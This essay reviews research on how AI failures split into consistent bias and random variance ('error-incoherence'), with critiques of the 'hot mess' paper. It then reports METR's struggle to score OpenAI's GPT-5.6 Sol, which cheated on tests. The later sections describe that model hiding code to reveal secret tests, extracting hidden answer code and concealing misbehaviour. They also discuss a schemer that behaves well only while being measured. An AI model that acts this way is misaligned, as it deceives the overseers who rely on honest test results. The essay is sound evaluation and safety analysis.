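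The last two rows show that a model can have high error-incoherence even if it makes the same error every time it fails. If a model gives one particular wrong answer in a share $q$ of its runs and the right answer in the rest, the error is $2q$ and the squared bias is $2q^2$, so the error-incoherence is $1-q$. A model that pursued a wrong goal in one run out of ten would score 90%, almost the same as a model that made random errors equally often.

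Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and questions about a model's attitude to topics such as its own survival. They also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

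Across these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the team split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Answers to open-ended safety questions, which had no single right answer to measure bias against, also varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected.

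In the squared-error version, more frequent mistakes lower error-incoherence, whether the wrong answers are always the same or random. This doesn't support the claim, made by one reader of the paper, that the result is obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes.

The coding result has an exact meaning. The paper records which unit tests each run passes. If test $j$ fails in a share $q_j$ of the runs, the error-incoherence for one problem is

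$$\frac{\sum_j q_j(1-q_j)}{\sum_j q_j}$$

If one of two tests always fails and the other always passes, this measure is 0%. If both fail half the time, it is 50%, though the average score is the same. So the longer coding runs didn't fail many more tests than the shorter ones, but their failures were less concentrated on tests that the model always fails.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In the bowl-shaped task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. Allowing more reasoning lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered variance in proportion to the number averaged, though an agent can rarely do this with actions it can't undo.

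The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and that work on badly specified goals therefore deserves relatively more attention.

### What else produces bias

Bias can come from a misconception shared across runs as well as from a wrong objective, which that conclusion overlooks. If a model has learned something false about chemistry, it will give the same wrong answer in all 30 runs even though its objective is to answer correctly. In real play, KataGo failed to recognize ring attacks and kept losing to them in much the same way, even though its objective was to win.

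A faulty answer key also produces bias. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that no labels are wrong. If a label is wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer has an error on that question that is entirely bias. They divide bias into the model's average departure from the training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. But they used SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct solutions. If a model's correct solutions always fail such a test, the grader's error is counted as the model's bias.

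A model can also have high bias because it is unable to do the task. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, RobertM argues that the smallest networks in the bowl-shaped task have high bias because they can't follow the path, not because they are aiming somewhere else. He also objects that the paper's use of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's everyday meaning, since a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The paper's side accepted part of this criticism in a reply, and the revised text uses the term "error-incoherence".

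Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the study. He argues that companies work hard to lower their models' total error, and that the open question is what the remaining errors will look like. He expects measured trends to answer that better than thought experiments will.

Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagree about a system that schemes, meaning it hides a goal its developers would reject. Sohl-Dickstein says scheming would show up as bias, because the system would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. RobertM says the system would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right about a schemer that acts on its goal in most of the measured runs. A schemer that waits until after the test makes no relevant errors during it, and one that acts in only a few runs adds mostly to the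 variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This explanation doesn't dispute the correlation, but it weakens any claim that long reasoning makes models erratic.

Variance may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read from one that never looked for the information it needed and one that had the information but weighed it badly. It proposes repeating the information just before the decision, and separately giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that remain after both changes would be faults in the agent's values. The post predicts few such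 failures but reports no results. These changes would come close to testing Christiano's distinction directly, which measuring the spread of the answers can't do.

### Eleven hours or 270

When an agent passes a test by cheating, the evaluator has to decide whether it failed at the task or succeeded at something else. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this isn't how long the model can run without stopping.

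METR (2026) found more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

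| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating relies on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though nobody observed whether it could. Counting it as success assumes that finding a hole in the test takes the same ability as doing the work. Leaving those runs out assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no runs left.

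The lowest figure is the most sensible answer to the question of which tasks the model completes as asked. On that figure it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It is a poor guide to what the model could do if it stopped cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and relied instead on the general trend and on other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication.)

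The figures also don't show why the model cheated. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. If stating the rules more plainly stopped the cheating, some of it was probably a misunderstanding. Concealment is evidence against a misunderstanding, and METR lists concealing misbehavior among this model's tendencies, partly because of incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
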